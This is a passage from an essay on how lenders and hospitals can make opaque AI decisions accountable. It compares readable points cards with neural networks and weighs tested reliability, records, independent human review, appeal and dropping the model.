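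In the loan example, the lender can add a line to its points card that subtracts 20 points for having both a new job and high debt. The card already starts at 50, adds 10 for a new job, and subtracts 20 for high debt, so the refused applicant now scores 50 + 10 − 20 − 20 = 20. All four scores then match the network's exactly, so the lender loses no accuracy.

One advantage is that the extra penalty is now visible. A manager who reads the last line can ask how many borrowers it is based on, learn that there were only eight, and delete it. The network applied the same penalty, but nobody could see it without testing for it.

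Rudin's claim is most plausible for this kind of data, where each entry, such as age, income or the number of missed payments, already means something. A readable model can combine these facts directly, but it can still become too large to follow. Thirty facts make 435 possible pairs, and a card with a line for each pair would be hard to use, so developers have to find a short card that works well.

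A single pixel in an image means almost nothing. A weighted sum of the pixels in a breast X-ray would be simple, but the weights would be meaningless to a radiologist, and the result could change if the patient stood slightly to one side. The useful features, such as the outline of a lump, are patterns across many pixels, and neural networks are good at finding them. A word means more than a pixel, but much of its meaning depends on the words around it.

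Researchers have designed image classifiers with built-in explanations, including the one in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. These explanations help, but a doctor who can see which region of an image the model used may still not know what it detected there. The evidence from tabular data does not establish that an interpretable model could match the best opaque ones on images or language.

A lender that receives letters could use a language model to extract the facts, ask the applicant to confirm them, and then calculate the score with the points card. The extraction would remain opaque, but the applicant could see and correct the results. This works less well for scans, because a radiologist can check whether the software has measured a lump correctly but a patient can't.

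*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate post hoc explanations can improve users' practical understanding of a system and help clinicians justify their decisions. That is a reasonable case for giving them to a trained doctor who can check them against the patient, but a poor one for sending them to a loan applicant who has no way to check them.

### What a policy could promise instead

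A company can make other promises, instead of or in addition to explaining an opaque model, that each serve some of the purposes of an explanation.

| Promise | Purpose it serves | Purpose it leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model for the decision | Predicting and contesting a result | Showing that the rule is a good one |
| Tested reliability | Deciding when to trust the system | Giving a person reasons for their own result |
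| Records | Finding out what happened and who was responsible | Understanding why, unless someone runs further tests |
| Human reasons that stand on their own | Contesting a decision and showing respect | Understanding what the model contributed |
| Appeal | Correcting a wrong decision | Knowing whether there are grounds to appeal |
| No use of the model | Avoiding decisions based on unexplained outputs | Ensuring that whatever replaces it is accurate and fair |

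The longer points card is a model people can read, and the lender could adopt it tomorrow and give every applicant a copy. A hospital could use a similar card to estimate risk from a radiologist's measurements, but a card could not easily replace the software that analyzes the scan.

A promise of tested reliability suits the scan better, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which readings were wrong. The company should publish how many cancers the software misses and how many false alarms it raises, for different groups of patients, because overall accuracy can mislead. If 10 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, software that calls every scan clear is 99% accurate but misses every case. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or that clinicians decide well with it. Hospitals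 can directly test both the model's performance in new settings and the decisions clinicians make with it.

Good test results are not always enough. Durán and Jongsma, who also put reliability first, require the system's inputs to be sensible evidence for its conclusion. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this requirement even if it tested well, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality.

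The lender would keep a record of each application, its score and the version of the network that produced it. The hospital would keep the scan, the software's reading and the radiologist's own opinion, preferably written before she saw the software's. A column in the Indian newspaper Mint argues that companies should monitor what AI systems do, and have people intervene when a system crosses fixed limits, instead of requiring explanations from it. For example, the lender could set up an alert for when refusals of people with new jobs double in a month. This could expose a fault quickly, but an applicant refused while the number of refusals was within the limits would learn nothing from it.

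Buijsman favours letting an opaque system help with a decision when the person responsible can explain the decision without mentioning the system. He describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. A woman had further tests if either flagged her scan. This saved work and found more cancers, and the final diagnosis rested on the further tests.

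He also describes a health insurer whose software approves claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. The lender could do the same. Its network would approve anyone who scored 45 or more, and a loan officer would read the other applications without seeing their scores. If he refused the applicant because of her debt, he could tell her that was his reason.

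The arrangement has weaknesses that Buijsman says little about. The officer knows the network did not approve anyone whose file reaches him, so he may expect to refuse them. The network also determines who gets a quick approval and who has to wait, possibly unfairly. In the screening trial, a woman whose scan only the AI had flagged could learn from further tests whether she had cancer, but she might not learn why the AI had flagged it.

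In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also shift the emphasis from explaining systems to justifying their use. They report that critics describe post hoc explanations as rationalisations. The officer's own reasons can also be rationalisations, unless he forms his view before he knows the model's.

Like Lipton, Vredenburgh argues that an explanation is of little use without a way to change the decision. She adds that someone who can appeal but knows nothing about the decision cannot tell whether an appeal is worth making. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, people received notices that gave only "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Previously, they could have called a caseworker and found out which signature or document was missing.

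The lender could promise a review by an employee with the authority to overrule the network, and help from an adviser outside the lending team. For a scan, the equivalent is a second reading by a radiologist who has not seen the first reading. Neither review helps much if the reviewer only checks that the computer produced the result.

**No use of the model.** Robbins's conclusion and IBM's older rule about unexplainable systems both lead to this promise. The lender could give up the network without changing any decisions, because the original points card approves and refuses the same four kinds of applicant. A hospital would lose much more if it stopped using software that found cancers its radiologists missed.
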